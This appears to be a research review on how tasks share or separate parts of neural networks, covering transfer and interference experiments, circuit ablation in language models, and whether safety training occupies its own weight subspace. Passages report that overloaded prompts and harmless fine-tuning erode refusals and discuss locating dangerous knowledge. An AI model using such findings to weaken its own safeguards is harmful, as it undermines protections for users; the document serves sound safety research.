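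Gong tested both explanations in 15 models and found that the trouble was mainly in using the information, not looking it up. When a model missed a true match two to four places back, the parts that look up information were focused elsewhere in only 7–16% of cases, and sharpening their focus barely helped. Partly erasing the identity of the competing letters from the model's activations improved performance in 42 of 43 tests, while erasing a random part of the same size had no effect. With letters two places back, a probe could tell true matches from misplaced ones almost perfectly, although the models' answers hardly distinguished them.

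Emura and Sugawara cite earlier work in which overloaded prompts weakened models' safety mechanisms. This is a good reason to test refusals in long and demanding prompts but, as in the human experiments, worse performance alone doesn't show that the tasks share part of the network. The model might fail to detect that the request is harmful, or detect it and answer anyway. In the second case, a probe could still flag the request.

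## Small networks trained on several tasks under controlled conditions

A language model learns many tasks from its training text, and nobody chose how similar those tasks are. Researchers who train a small network can choose the tasks, what the tasks have in common, the order of training and the number of neurons. They can also train hundreds of copies and examine every weight. If two tasks interfere, the researchers can usually work out why, which is rarely possible from a model's answers to prompts alone.

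### Learning a second rule and returning to the first

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught people and networks the same tasks. The 305 participants learned where on a ring six fictional plants grow in summer and in winter. Each plant had its own summer location, and the same rule determined every plant's winter location, for example 120° clockwise from its summer one.

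After 120 trials, six new plants appeared for another 120 trials. The rule stayed the same for 103 people (the Same group), shifted by 30° for 101 (the Near group), and shifted by 180° for 101 (the Far group). Nobody told the participants that a new task had begun. Everyone then returned to the first six plants, without feedback on their winter locations. Each person had a matching network that received the same plants in the same order.

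A smaller drop in winter accuracy when the new plants first appeared meant better transfer. Accuracy runs from 0, for an answer on the opposite side of the ring, to 1, for an exact answer. Interference was the probability of applying the second rule to the first plants when those plants reappeared. The table gives the differences between groups, with 95% confidence intervals for people. The effect size d is the difference divided by the typical spread within a group.

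| Difference between groups | People | d in people | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer: Same better than Far | 0.19 to 0.29 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| Transfer: Near better than Far | 0.13 to 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Interference: Near worse than Far | 0.08 to 0.31 | 0.53 | about 1 |

Similar rules therefore helped people learn the second task but made them more likely to lose the first. Both effects appeared in the first sample and in a planned replication. The networks showed the same pattern in an extreme form. Those in the Near group applied the new rule to all the old plants, while those in the Far group applied it to none.

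The human result on interference leaves out 28 people who kept using the first rule throughout the second task. Holton and colleagues had planned this exclusion, which makes sense because a second rule that someone never learned can't interfere with the first. But 21 of the 28 were in the Near group. They would probably have kept using the first rule at the end too, so including them would have made the difference between the groups smaller.

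### Why opposite rules interfere less

The networks were simple enough to show where the interference came from. They had two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, although the main results also held in networks with ReLUs. After the first task, the hidden activity for the six plants lay in a plane. A plant's position in this plane gave its summer location, and the output weights rotated the same position by 120° to give the winter location.

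In the Same and Near groups, the angle between the planes for the two tasks was 0°. The network could place new plants in the same plane as the old ones, so it already had a rule for them. If the new rule differed by 30°, the network only had to rotate its output weights a little further. But the old plants used the same weights, so their winter locations also moved.

When the two tasks have opposite rules, feedback on a new plant's summer location pulls the network's representation of that plant towards one point in the existing plane, and feedback on its winter location pulls it towards the opposite point. These pulls cancel out, so learning stalls until the network develops a second plane. Networks in the Far group did learn the second task slowly at first. Their second plane was at 90° to the first, and they retained the old rule.

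The 180° shift is the only one that puts the correct answers for the two tasks at right angles. A plant's correct answers are two coordinates for summer and two for winter, which together make a point in four dimensions. Each rule confines these points to a plane, and the angle between the planes for two rules is half the difference between the rules, so it is 15° for the Near group and 90° for the Far group. A shift of 90° would put the planes 45° apart, and the experiment doesn't show whether a network would then reuse the old plane, build a new one or do some of each.

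If fine-tuning a language model worked the same way, the training most likely to damage a refusal would use requests much like the ones the model refuses, but with slightly different correct answers.

### Equal scores with different overlap

When people in the Near group returned to the first plants, 38 applied the new rule and 42 went back to the old one. Holton and colleagues call the 38 lumpers and the 42 splitters, after Charles Darwin's names for biologists who prefer few species and those who prefer many.

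They reproduced much of this difference in networks by changing only the size of the starting weights. In the rich regime, the weights start small, so training has to build the hidden patterns almost from nothing and builds little more than the task needs. In the lazy regime, the weights start large, so random connections already give each plant a distinct pattern across many dimensions, and training mostly uses these patterns as they are.

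| Accuracy | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change when the new plants appeared | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| A plant whose winter location they never saw | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Summer locations in the first task | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Lumpers did better wherever the rule helped, while splitters were better at remembering individual plants. Splitters also remembered more often whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the experiment (90% against 76%). Because each group did better at something, it is unlikely that one was simply paying more attention.

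In the rich networks, the angle between the planes for the two tasks averaged 0.49°, and the probability of applying the new rule to the old plants was 1. In the lazy networks, the angle was 75.1° and the probability was 0.20. There were no brain recordings, so the match between people and networks is based only on behaviour. The size of a network's starting weights also has no direct counterpart in the brain.

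Both kinds of network learned both tasks, so a test at the end of each stage of training would not have revealed how differently they stored them. The difference appeared only in the test on the plant with the missing winter location and in the return to the first task. How much two behaviours overlap therefore depends both on the behaviours and on how training began. Finding that refusal has its own directions in one language model would be weak evidence that it does in another model that refuses equally well.

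### Similar tasks learned side by side

Training on several tasks at once helped Caruana's networks, but it doesn't always make similar tasks easier. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether seeds would grow. The type of seed indicated whether the answer depended on the strength of a sun symbol and a water symbol or on the seed's position on the screen. Both kinds of information were always visible.

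In one experiment, 27 people learned two tasks in which the same hidden rule linked the information to the outcome, while another 27 learned two tasks with different rules. The same-rule group got 60% of their answers right in training, compared with 67% for the other group (d = 0.80). The gap was smaller in a later test and no longer statistically significant. Networks that learned similar tasks also needed more training before their internal patterns for the tasks separated.

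This is probably because these learners had to ignore information that the rule could also be applied to. Applying the right rule to the wrong information would still produce an answer, but often a wrong one. Caruana's networks didn't have this problem because every task used the same road image and had its own output. Similarity seems to help when tasks can use the same information, but to hurt when the learner has to keep each task's information separate.

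### Sharing with neurons to spare

If networks shared parts only because they had too few neurons, larger models would tend to keep tasks separate. One small experiment suggests this. Menghi, Kacar and Penny (2021), in *Multitask learning over shared subspaces*, asked 80 people to make predictions from a pair of pie charts, first about the weather and then about a coin. For half of them, both predictions depended on the same quantity, either the sum of the filled slices or the difference between the charts. These people tended either to do better on the second task or to have scores that rose and fell together on the two tasks.

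A network with one neuron in its first hidden layer showed similar transfer, but a network with two did not, presumably because the second task could use the spare neuron. The training method also protected weights important for the first task, and without this protection the transfer disappeared.

By contrast, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on two memory tasks at once and found that the tasks still shared parts when the networks were nearly ten times larger and had no random noise in their inputs or neurons. Scarcity therefore can't be the only reason for sharing. Another may be that shared representations are faster to learn, as Musslick and colleagues found.

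### Reusable steps in recurrent networks

In their main experiments, Driscoll and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks modelled on animal experiments. In a typical task, the network received a direction and had to respond in that direction or the opposite one, either immediately or after a delay. Other tasks required it to combine signals or sort directions into categories. A separate input specified the task.

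To find out how the networks worked, Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input doesn't change. A network that has to remember a direction can use a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. The activity settles at the right point and stays there until it is time to respond. They call an arrangement like this, which performs one step of a computation, a dynamical motif.

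Several tasks that involved remembering a direction used the same ring. To check this, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the input for one task into the input for another and followed the fixed points. If the ring moved smoothly without breaking up, they concluded that the two tasks shared it. Other pairs of tasks failed this test. The relevant fixed point jumped when the input was changed between a task requiring a delayed response in the opposite direction and one requiring an immediate response in the same direction. A different route between the inputs might still have revealed a connection, so the test is better at showing that tasks share a motif than that they don't.

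Earlier work on a network trained on 20 tasks had found clusters of neurons that each served a group of tasks. Switching off a cluster harmed only tasks that shared some computation, which Driscoll and colleagues could explain by looking at the network's fixed points. When they switched off a cluster involved in delayed responses, only tasks with a delayed response suffered. The fixed points used for responding were damaged, but those used to process the stimulus hardly changed. Switching off a cluster for responses opposite to the stimulus left responses in the same direction as the stimulus almost intact.

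The natural unit in these networks is therefore a step that several tasks share, and only a few tasks had steps of their own. If a dangerous skill consisted entirely of shared steps, there would be little to delete that only that skill used, apart from whatever combines the steps. The skill might also return easily after deletion, because networks that already had suitable steps quickly learned new tasks by reusing them.

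In networks whose neurons could have only positive activations, each cluster was a separate group of neurons and easy to see. If activations could also be negative, similar clusters existed as directions spread over many neurons. Sorting those neurons by the tasks they served would have shown no clear groups, and a researcher might have concluded that the tasks could not be separated. Driscoll and colleagues found the structure by comparing the patterns for whole stages of a task. It persisted across 48 combinations of network design and training settings.

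### More separation in later layers

Networks with several layers can share parts at one depth and separate tasks at another. When Ravi and colleagues trained their drone networks to do two tasks at once, the tasks' internal patterns moved apart most in the later layers, which the researchers suggest contribute more directly to interference between the tasks. The networks started with heavily shared representations and all received the same examples in the same order, so the pressure to multitask must have caused the separation.

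Ravi and colleagues also built an algorithm to decide when separation was worth the slower learning. In each of 5,000 trials, it chose whether the network should do its tasks one at a time or together. Doing them one at a time divided the reward for each task by 1 + c, where c was a penalty between 0 and 1 that the algorithm inferred from experience. The algorithm estimated how rewards would grow under each option and usually chose the one that looked better in the long term.

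The algorithm's total reward came close to that of the better option. As the cost rose, it chose to do the tasks one at a time less often. Noisy inputs seemed to make sharing more worthwhile, perhaps because pooling information from several tasks matters more when each example is less reliable. Sagiv and colleagues had reached similar conclusions using learning curves they specified in advance, whereas here a real network learned the tasks.

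### A penalty on connections

Like pressure to multitask, a penalty on connections can separate tasks, as Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) showed in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It learned to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from two seven-digit binary strings, a and b, with a separate set of outputs for each calculation. They trained 30 networks for each penalty setting.

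The penalty added the average absolute size of the weights to the error that training reduces. It pushes small weights towards zero as hard as large ones, so weights that contribute little shrink to almost nothing. A penalty on squared weights becomes weaker as a weight shrinks, so many small weights remain. In the experiment, the squared penalty produced larger and less specialised subnetworks.

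To measure specialisation, Shi, Ouyang and Qian estimated how much the answer to each rule would change without each weight. They then worked out what share of a weight's total importance belonged to each rule. If these shares are p₁ to p₅, the weight's score is

(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅² − 0.2) / 0.8.

A weight that matters equally for all five rules scores 0, one that matters equally for two scores 0.375, and one that matters for a single rule scores 1. The modularity of a layer is the average score of its weights, with more important weights counting for more.

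Without a penalty, the median modularity after 5,000 rounds of training was 0.278 in the first layer, 0.375 in the second and 0.277 in the third. A weak penalty raised it to 0.440 in the second layer and 0.481 in the third. A penalty five times as strong raised it to 0.883 in the third layer. A weight would score about that if 95% of its importance belonged to one rule and 5% to another. Doubling the stronger penalty gave 0.874, so the effect had levelled off. The first layer stayed much less specialised throughout.

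This specialisation developed gradually. Third-layer modularity was only 0.516 after 1,000 rounds with the penalty that eventually gave 0.883. The layers may differ because all five rules start from the same digits and can use the same early features, while later layers have to turn these features into five different answers.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian then kept only the weights that mattered most for one rule and switched off the rest. With the stronger penalties, these subnetworks were almost as accurate on their own rule as the full network, but did worse on the other rules. The approach also worked with logical rules, with pictures of digits and in 23 small transformers, the type of network used in language models.

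Keeping only one subnetwork shows that it is enough for its task. It doesn't show that the network could still do the other tasks without it, because the subnetwork includes early weights that other rules also need. Deleting only the specialised late weights would do less damage, but retraining could reconnect what remains, as in the two-squares network.

An experiment by Shi, Ouyang and Qian gives another reason to doubt that removing a subnetwork would remove the ability. They computed a(a + b) without the subnetwork for that rule by passing the addition subnetwork's answer to the multiplication subnetwork, with no retraining. With the two strongest penalties, this was at least as accurate as the full network. The researchers connected the subnetworks by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would form this connection itself. But it does show that the subnetworks for other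 tasks can still contain the operations needed for a skill.

Giving one rule more weight in training did not reliably isolate it in its own part of the network. Errors on the chosen rule counted five times as much as errors on the others. Emphasising ab or a(a + b) improved accuracy on all five rules. Emphasising a² or b² improved accuracy on that rule but reduced it on the others, and made the subnetworks less specialised. Emphasising a + b reduced accuracy even on a + b itself. Giving refusals more weight when training a language model might therefore make them more reliable without giving them their own part of the network.

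The separate outputs may also make specialisation easier. The last hidden layer feeds five sets of outputs, so each neuron in that layer can specialise in one set. A language model, by contrast, uses the same outputs for every task and often has to infer the task. Shi, Ouyang and Qian acknowledge that similar subnetworks may not appear when the boundaries between tasks are less clear.

### More tasks, fewer explanations

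Even a complete record of a network's weights and activations may not reveal which parts produce a behaviour, because several explanations can fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Each explanation consists of an algorithm and the parts of the network that carry it out.

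Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that had learned XOR, a logic gate that is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. They found 85 circuits in the network that could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly without the rest of the network. They could interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. This gave more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

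They also worked in the reverse order, first proposing an algorithm and then looking for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with activations from a different input. The match passed if the network's answer changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. For two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches in the same network. Because both algorithms passed, even this strict causal test could not determine which one the network used.

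Méloux and colleagues then trained networks of this size on one to six gates at once, with the same two inputs and a separate output for each gate. With both methods, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four (p = 0.05), and did not change significantly after that.

Adding gates to the same six hidden neurons made each gate easier to explain, so sharing doesn't always obscure how a network works. This is probably because a network with one easy task has more neurons than it needs. A circuit can include or leave out a neuron that the task doesn't need, and each choice gives another valid circuit. Additional tasks use the spare neurons and leave fewer choices.

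This result is about locating a behaviour, not removing it, because a gate's circuit could still contain neurons that other gates need. Méloux and colleagues also didn't measure how much the gates' circuits overlapped, so the loss of spare capacity may explain the result better than sharing does. A p-value of 0.05 is also weak support for a general claim.

The result is also hard to extend to large models, because adding neurons has the opposite effect. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five in networks trained on a single gate, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. A language model learns far more tasks and has far more neurons than these networks, and it isn't known which effect is stronger at that scale.

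Méloux and colleagues tested part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three neurons, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last three layers alone. The test shows that competing explanations can also occur in a larger network. It does not show that training such a network on more tasks would reduce their number, because this network had only one task.

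## Removing parts of trained models to see which tasks fail

Méloux and colleagues could search a network with six hidden neurons almost exhaustively. Even a small language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers use a cruder test. They remove the parts that seem to matter for one task and check which tasks fail. The result depends heavily on whether they remove whole layers, smaller units within a layer or single neurons.

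### Own task, other tasks and a random set

The models in these experiments are transformers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP block, an ordinary layer of neurons that processes each word separately. Every head and block adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input.

Suppose a model gets 90% of addition problems right, but only 35% after a researcher removes its addition circuit, the parts that seem to matter for addition. This drop proves little by itself, because removing almost anything harms a model. If removing a random set of parts of the same size lowers the score to 80%, the circuit accounts for the other 45 points of the drop. But the circuit may matter for every task, so the researcher also has to remove the circuits for other tasks. If removing the logic circuit also lowers the addition score to 35%,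 the addition circuit isn't specific to addition.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made both comparisons in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights. They used six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- working out who receives an object in a sentence about two people
- finding an object's colour in a passage
- answering easy school science questions
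- answering hard school science questions

For each task, the researchers took 1,000 examples and paired each one with a slightly altered version that had a different answer. They estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the difference between the two. The top 10% of parts formed the circuit for each example, and the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the circuit for the task. The researchers then set the outputs of the parts in the task's circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples.

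Measuring each part's contribution directly would take a separate run of the model for every part. Li and Subramani used two faster methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate all the contributions together by tracing effects backwards through the network. They applied both to circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks, and to circuits made of single neurons from the MLP blocks:

| Parts and method | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra damage compared with a random set (share of normal accuracy) | Extra damage compared with other tasks' circuits |
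|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

### Circuits of heads and whole blocks

Removing a task's own circuit of heads and blocks hurts that task barely more than removing the circuit for a different task. It does more damage than removing a random set, though, and mostly the same parts matter from one example to the next.

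Some of this is unavoidable when the parts are so large. Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, has only 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. With EAP-IG, an average of 23.7 of the 24 most important parts for an addition problem were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so these circuits were almost certain to recur and overlap. Removing nearly every MLP block would also wreck the model, whichever task the circuit came from.

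This doesn't explain the results for the three Llama and Qwen models, where heads made up between half and three quarters of each EAP-IG circuit. Removing a task's own circuit from these models still did anywhere from 0.6 points less to 2.7 points more damage than removing another task's. With RelP, the gap was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and about one point or less in the other three, so nearly all of the 5.4-point average came from Gemma.

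To measure how much two circuits overlap, Li and Subramani divided the number of parts in both circuits by the number in at least one of them:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If addition uses parts 1 to 4 and logic uses parts 3 to 6, they share two of the six parts used by either task, so their overlap is 0.33. Identical circuits have an overlap of 1. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. For two circuits of equal size, this means about 72% of the parts in each are also in the other.

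Li and Subramani then removed only the parts that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, removing these parts harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained them. Addition was the exception, because when its exclusive parts were removed, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. These blocks probably do work that any task needs, such as converting words into a usable form. Superposition could also produce the overlap, since two tasks may use different features in the same block.

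### Circuits of single neurons

By contrast, removing a task's own neurons did far more damage to it than removing another task's, and the neuron circuits hardly overlapped. The main overlap was between the easy and hard science questions. Setting a part to zero may push a network into a state it never normally reaches, so Li and Subramani also replaced each activation with its average. The gaps for neurons grew to 36.1 and 30.7 points, while those for heads and blocks stayed small, at 1.6 and 6.9.

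Most of the neurons that matter for one example do not matter for the next. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for a single example has about 24,000 neurons, while the circuit for a whole task has about 2,200. Removing those 2,200 neurons usually does serious damage, but they do not include most of the neurons the model uses for any particular example.

Neurons might be the wrong unit to test, because one neuron can take part in several features. Li and Subramani repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, which re-describes a layer's activity using a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. Circuits made of these features needed about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits and were just as specific. But on average, 17% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9% for neurons in the same model, and most of that improvement came from the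 addition task.

For the sentences about two people, Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that most examples had in common, and the model still named the right person every time. When they instead removed the most important features for each sentence separately, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They concluded that the common features represent the sentence's template, while the features that select the name vary from sentence to sentence. A refusal circuit built from many harmful requests might likewise contain what the requests have in common and leave out much of what decides the answer.

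### Two methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP often produced different circuits for the same task in the same model. Their average overlap was only 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped much more, at 0.56, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Both kinds of circuit could still be real, because Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits for one behaviour even in a tiny network. But a claim that two behaviours do or don't share a circuit means little unless it holds for more than one method. The contrast between large parts and neurons held for both methods.

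Li and Subramani's models were small, and none of the tasks required a long answer. Larger models may have enough capacity for circuits that are both stable and specific, but nobody has yet repeated the comparison on them.

### Shared parts and shared methods

Earlier work had taken shared parts as a sign that tasks share a method. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Jack Merullo and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, does two tasks. One was to name the person who receives something in a sentence about two people, and the other was to name the colour of an object from a list. Both require the model to pick one item from the text and ignore similar ones. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78% of their attention heads, and Merullo and colleagues concluded that the model reuses general-purpose steps.

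Li and Subramani object that a part may belong to both circuits only because every task needs it. The circuits they found for addition and science questions overlapped heavily, although the tasks have little in common. The 78% overlap is therefore weaker evidence of a shared method than it seems, but Merullo and colleagues also based their conclusion on what the heads did.

Tasks can also share parts of a network only because their answers take the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that some attention heads chosen using a symbolic version of a task also affected a version in ordinary language. Both versions required a yes or no answer, so the heads might have helped to weigh the evidence or only to produce the answer.

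### Five heads for arithmetic

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found much more specific parts by looking only at attention heads. They switched off random sets of heads, recorded the model's score each time, and calculated which few heads best explained the drops in score. In a model with 1,024 heads, this took as few as 100 tests.

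They then removed the five most important heads for each skill in six models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Scores on maths word problems fell by 23 to 60 points, and on programming problems by 7 to 49. Removing the heads for swearing or rhyming also sharply reduced those abilities. The average score on four general tests never fell by more than 4 points.

These results conflict less with Li and Subramani's than they seem to, because Bair and colleagues excluded the most widely shared parts, which makes the rest look more specific. Li and Subramani's circuits contained dozens of parts, including the MLP blocks that many tasks need. Bair and colleagues left out MLP blocks and selected only five heads. They also set aside "universal heads" that affected many skills. Removing one of these from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores by 81 points in maths, 63 in programming and 38 on the general tests.

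The two studies agree about arithmetic, the one task for which Li and Subramani found exclusive heads and blocks that mattered mainly to that task. In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads accounted for most of the drop in maths performance. Earlier research had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. They therefore seem to fetch the numbers, a small but essential job, while the rest of the calculation happens elsewhere. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads specific to a task but removed most of the others, the model performed badly.

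### Shared neurons in models that process images

Tasks can also share more neurons than Li and Subramani found. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) studied two models that take images as well as text. The models performed four tasks on the same pictures: answering questions, reading text, writing captions and matching pictures to descriptions.

For each task, Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads that mattered most, then looked for neurons whose support for the right answer weakened when they disrupted those heads. Switching off the top 1% of neurons reduced scores by an average of 18% in one model and 22% in the other, compared with 1–2% for the same number of random neurons. Scores fell most on answering questions (27% and 37%) and least on matching descriptions (7% and 5%).

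Many of these neurons mattered for more than one task. Switching off these shared neurons generally did more damage than switching off neurons that mattered for only one, especially when question answering was one of the tasks that shared them. For captioning, the neurons shared with reading text mattered most, but when the researchers removed the writing from the pictures, the neurons shared with question answering mattered most.

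Wang and colleagues' comparison probably exaggerates the importance of sharing. For each task, they compared the damage from removing the neurons specific to it with the damage from removing whichever shared group did the most harm. The largest of several effects tends to exceed a single effect even if sharing makes no difference.

The overlap itself is easier to reconcile with Li and Subramani's results. All four tasks require the model to interpret the same pictures, so they are much more alike than addition and science questions. Li and Subramani also found that two closely related tasks, the sets of science questions, shared neurons. As in Caruana's small networks, related tasks seem to share the most. Removing a dangerous skill may therefore do the most harm to similar, harmless skills that a developer would want to keep.

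### Removing a part can improve one task

Removing parts of a model can improve its performance on a task, though so far it has mostly done harm. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched three models of about 3 billion weights each for attention heads whose removal helps with a task. They chose up to three heads per task and tested the choice on new examples. Performance improved in all twelve combinations of model and task. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where one model went from 70.4% to 83.5%. The other gains ranged from about 1 to 6 percentage points.

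They also proved that ordinary training can produce such a head. A simplified version of their example uses three numbers, U, V and W, each randomly 1 or −1. In task A, the network receives U and V and should answer V. In task B, it receives U and W and should answer 2U + W. The network has to multiply each number by a fixed weight, whichever task it is doing. Task A needs the weight for U to be 0, and task B needs it to be 2. The best compromise is 1, which gives an average squared error of 1 on both tasks.

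Suppose one head carries only U. Deleting it changes the weight for U from 1 to 0. The error on task A drops to 0, while the error on task B rises to 4. The average error doubles, so the head was useful overall even though deleting it improves performance on task A.

The theorem shows how such a head can arise. The network has three heads, and training starts from very small random weights. Each number then ends up almost entirely in one head, which is equally likely to be any of the three. V and W each end up in a different head from U with probability 2/3, so U has a head to itself with probability 4/9. If U shares its head with V, deleting that head also removes what task A needs.

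Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this explains the gains in real models, which are far more complicated. The experiment tested for improvements on one task at a time, so it doesn't show whether they made other tasks worse. But the theorem shows that a head isn't necessarily a defect just because deleting it makes a model better at answering medical questions. The same head might also make the model cautious about questions on poisons.

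### Selective damage without separate parts

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, have long argued about what selective damage proves. Their strongest evidence is a double dissociation, in which one patient is much worse at task 1 than task 2 and another shows the reverse. For example, one patient could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Neuropsychologists traditionally concluded that the brain handles the two kinds of word in separate modules.

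Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, showed that damage to different parts of a network can harm different abilities even when the network has no separate module for each ability. The network learned to produce a word's meaning from its spelling, then its pronunciation from its meaning. Extra "clean-up" neurons helped it settle on an exact meaning. Removing connections that led out of the spelling neurons mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections that led into the clean-up neurons mainly harmed concrete words.

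Concrete and abstract words used both sets of connections, but to different degrees. Concrete words had more features of meaning, such as size, colour and use, so the clean-up neurons could do more to correct an imperfect signal. Abstract words had fewer features and relied more on the direct signal from the spelling.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replied that Plaut's two sites of damage do different jobs, so the disagreement is mainly about what to call a module. The difference matters to researchers trying to locate a behaviour, because a part that one task relies on more than another may be a good target for an intervention even though it doesn't belong to that task alone.

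Bullinaria also warned that when a few neurons in a small network carry most of the signal, removing some neurons at random can make almost any task fail while the others survive. These accidental double dissociations disappeared in larger networks that spread the work more evenly across their neurons. He found that avoiding them can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden neurons as the task strictly requires.

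Chance can produce a double dissociation in another way. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) randomly damaged a single set of connections in 100 copies of a simple reading network. Most copies became worse at abstract words than concrete ones, but some showed the opposite. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes such cases as the two tails of a bell curve. Picking the most striking copy from each tail would give a double dissociation, even though both copies had the same kind of damage.

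Language model researchers can guard against this by removing many random sets of parts and reporting the average result, which was seldom possible with patients. Averaging doesn't help with Plaut's result, because it has a systematic cause.

A difference in difficulty between tasks can also look like specificity. Malharin and colleagues give the example of a damaged knee that prevents running but not walking, although both need the knee. Maths word problems take many steps, so a damaged model might fail them but still pass a multiple-choice test. This probably isn't the main explanation for Bair and colleagues' results, because in Llama 3.1 8B, removing the heads they found with word problems also lowered the score on a simple arithmetic test by 60 points, and that test had the same multiple-choice format as the general tests.

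### When other parts compensate

Removing an important part may also have surprisingly little effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they switched off the attention heads in one layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, a method that would encourage it to develop backups.

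The compensation happens while the model processes the same text, without any change to its weights. One cause is that some parts normally work against others. Suppose one head raises the score of the right name by 3, and a later head that counteracts confident predictions lowers it by 2. If a researcher removes the first head, the later one has less to counteract and might lower the score by only 0.5. The total then falls by 1.5, from 1 to −0.5, although the first head had contributed 3.

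*Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how attention heads compensate for removed ones in a small model completing sentences about two people. When the three heads that copy the right name to the output were removed, two heads that normally lower that name's score accounted for 39% of the compensation. Other heads that had contributed little also began to support the right name. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation for single heads across a wide range of ordinary text, though the amount varied by head.

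Ablation can therefore make an important part look unimportant. If a model keeps refusing harmful requests after a researcher removes a head, the head may still contribute to refusals in the intact model. To find out, the researcher can measure the head's direct effect on the output, before later parts adjust, or remove the head and its likely backups together.

### Dangerous knowledge at each level of detail

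Bair and colleagues also tried to locate hazardous knowledge, using multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found only weak signs of heads specific to this knowledge. The heads for the three subjects overlapped, and no method of choosing which heads to remove caused a large drop in performance.

In a smaller Llama model, removing a single attention head reduced the score on a test of dangerous knowledge to the level of guessing and hardly affected the average on three general tests. It also reduced scores to guessing on MMLU, a test of ordinary academic knowledge with a very similar format, so the head seems to help the model answer this type of question. The model may still have the dangerous knowledge and might reveal it in a written answer. Without MMLU as a comparison, the researchers could easily have concluded that they had found where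 the model stores this knowledge.

Removing attention heads can reveal a narrow operation, such as fetching the numbers in a sum, but a broad body of knowledge may have no dedicated heads. Whole MLP blocks are even less useful for locating a behaviour, because so many tasks depend on them. Removing neurons offers the best chance of harming one task more than others, at least when the tasks aren't closely related. But a set of neurons found using some dangerous questions may leave out most of those that matter for another question, so a test of removal has to include questions that are new in content as well as wording.

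## Whether safety training occupies its own part of the weights

A company usually trains a base language model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, producing an aligned model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's gives the exact change from this later training.

One view is that part of the change safety training makes to the weights is compact and specific to safety, so a developer could find and protect it. Several published defences assume this. The other view is that safety training changes the weights along the same directions as any other learning, so protecting those directions would also stop the model from learning new skills.

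The question matters because fine-tuning can easily erode safety behaviour, even when the new data is harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 maths problems. The resulting model gave unsafe answers to 66% of harmful requests. The figure was 46% when the model was fine-tuned on programming instead, but only 6% when it was fine-tuned on judging whether film reviews were positive.

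### Building a candidate safety subspace

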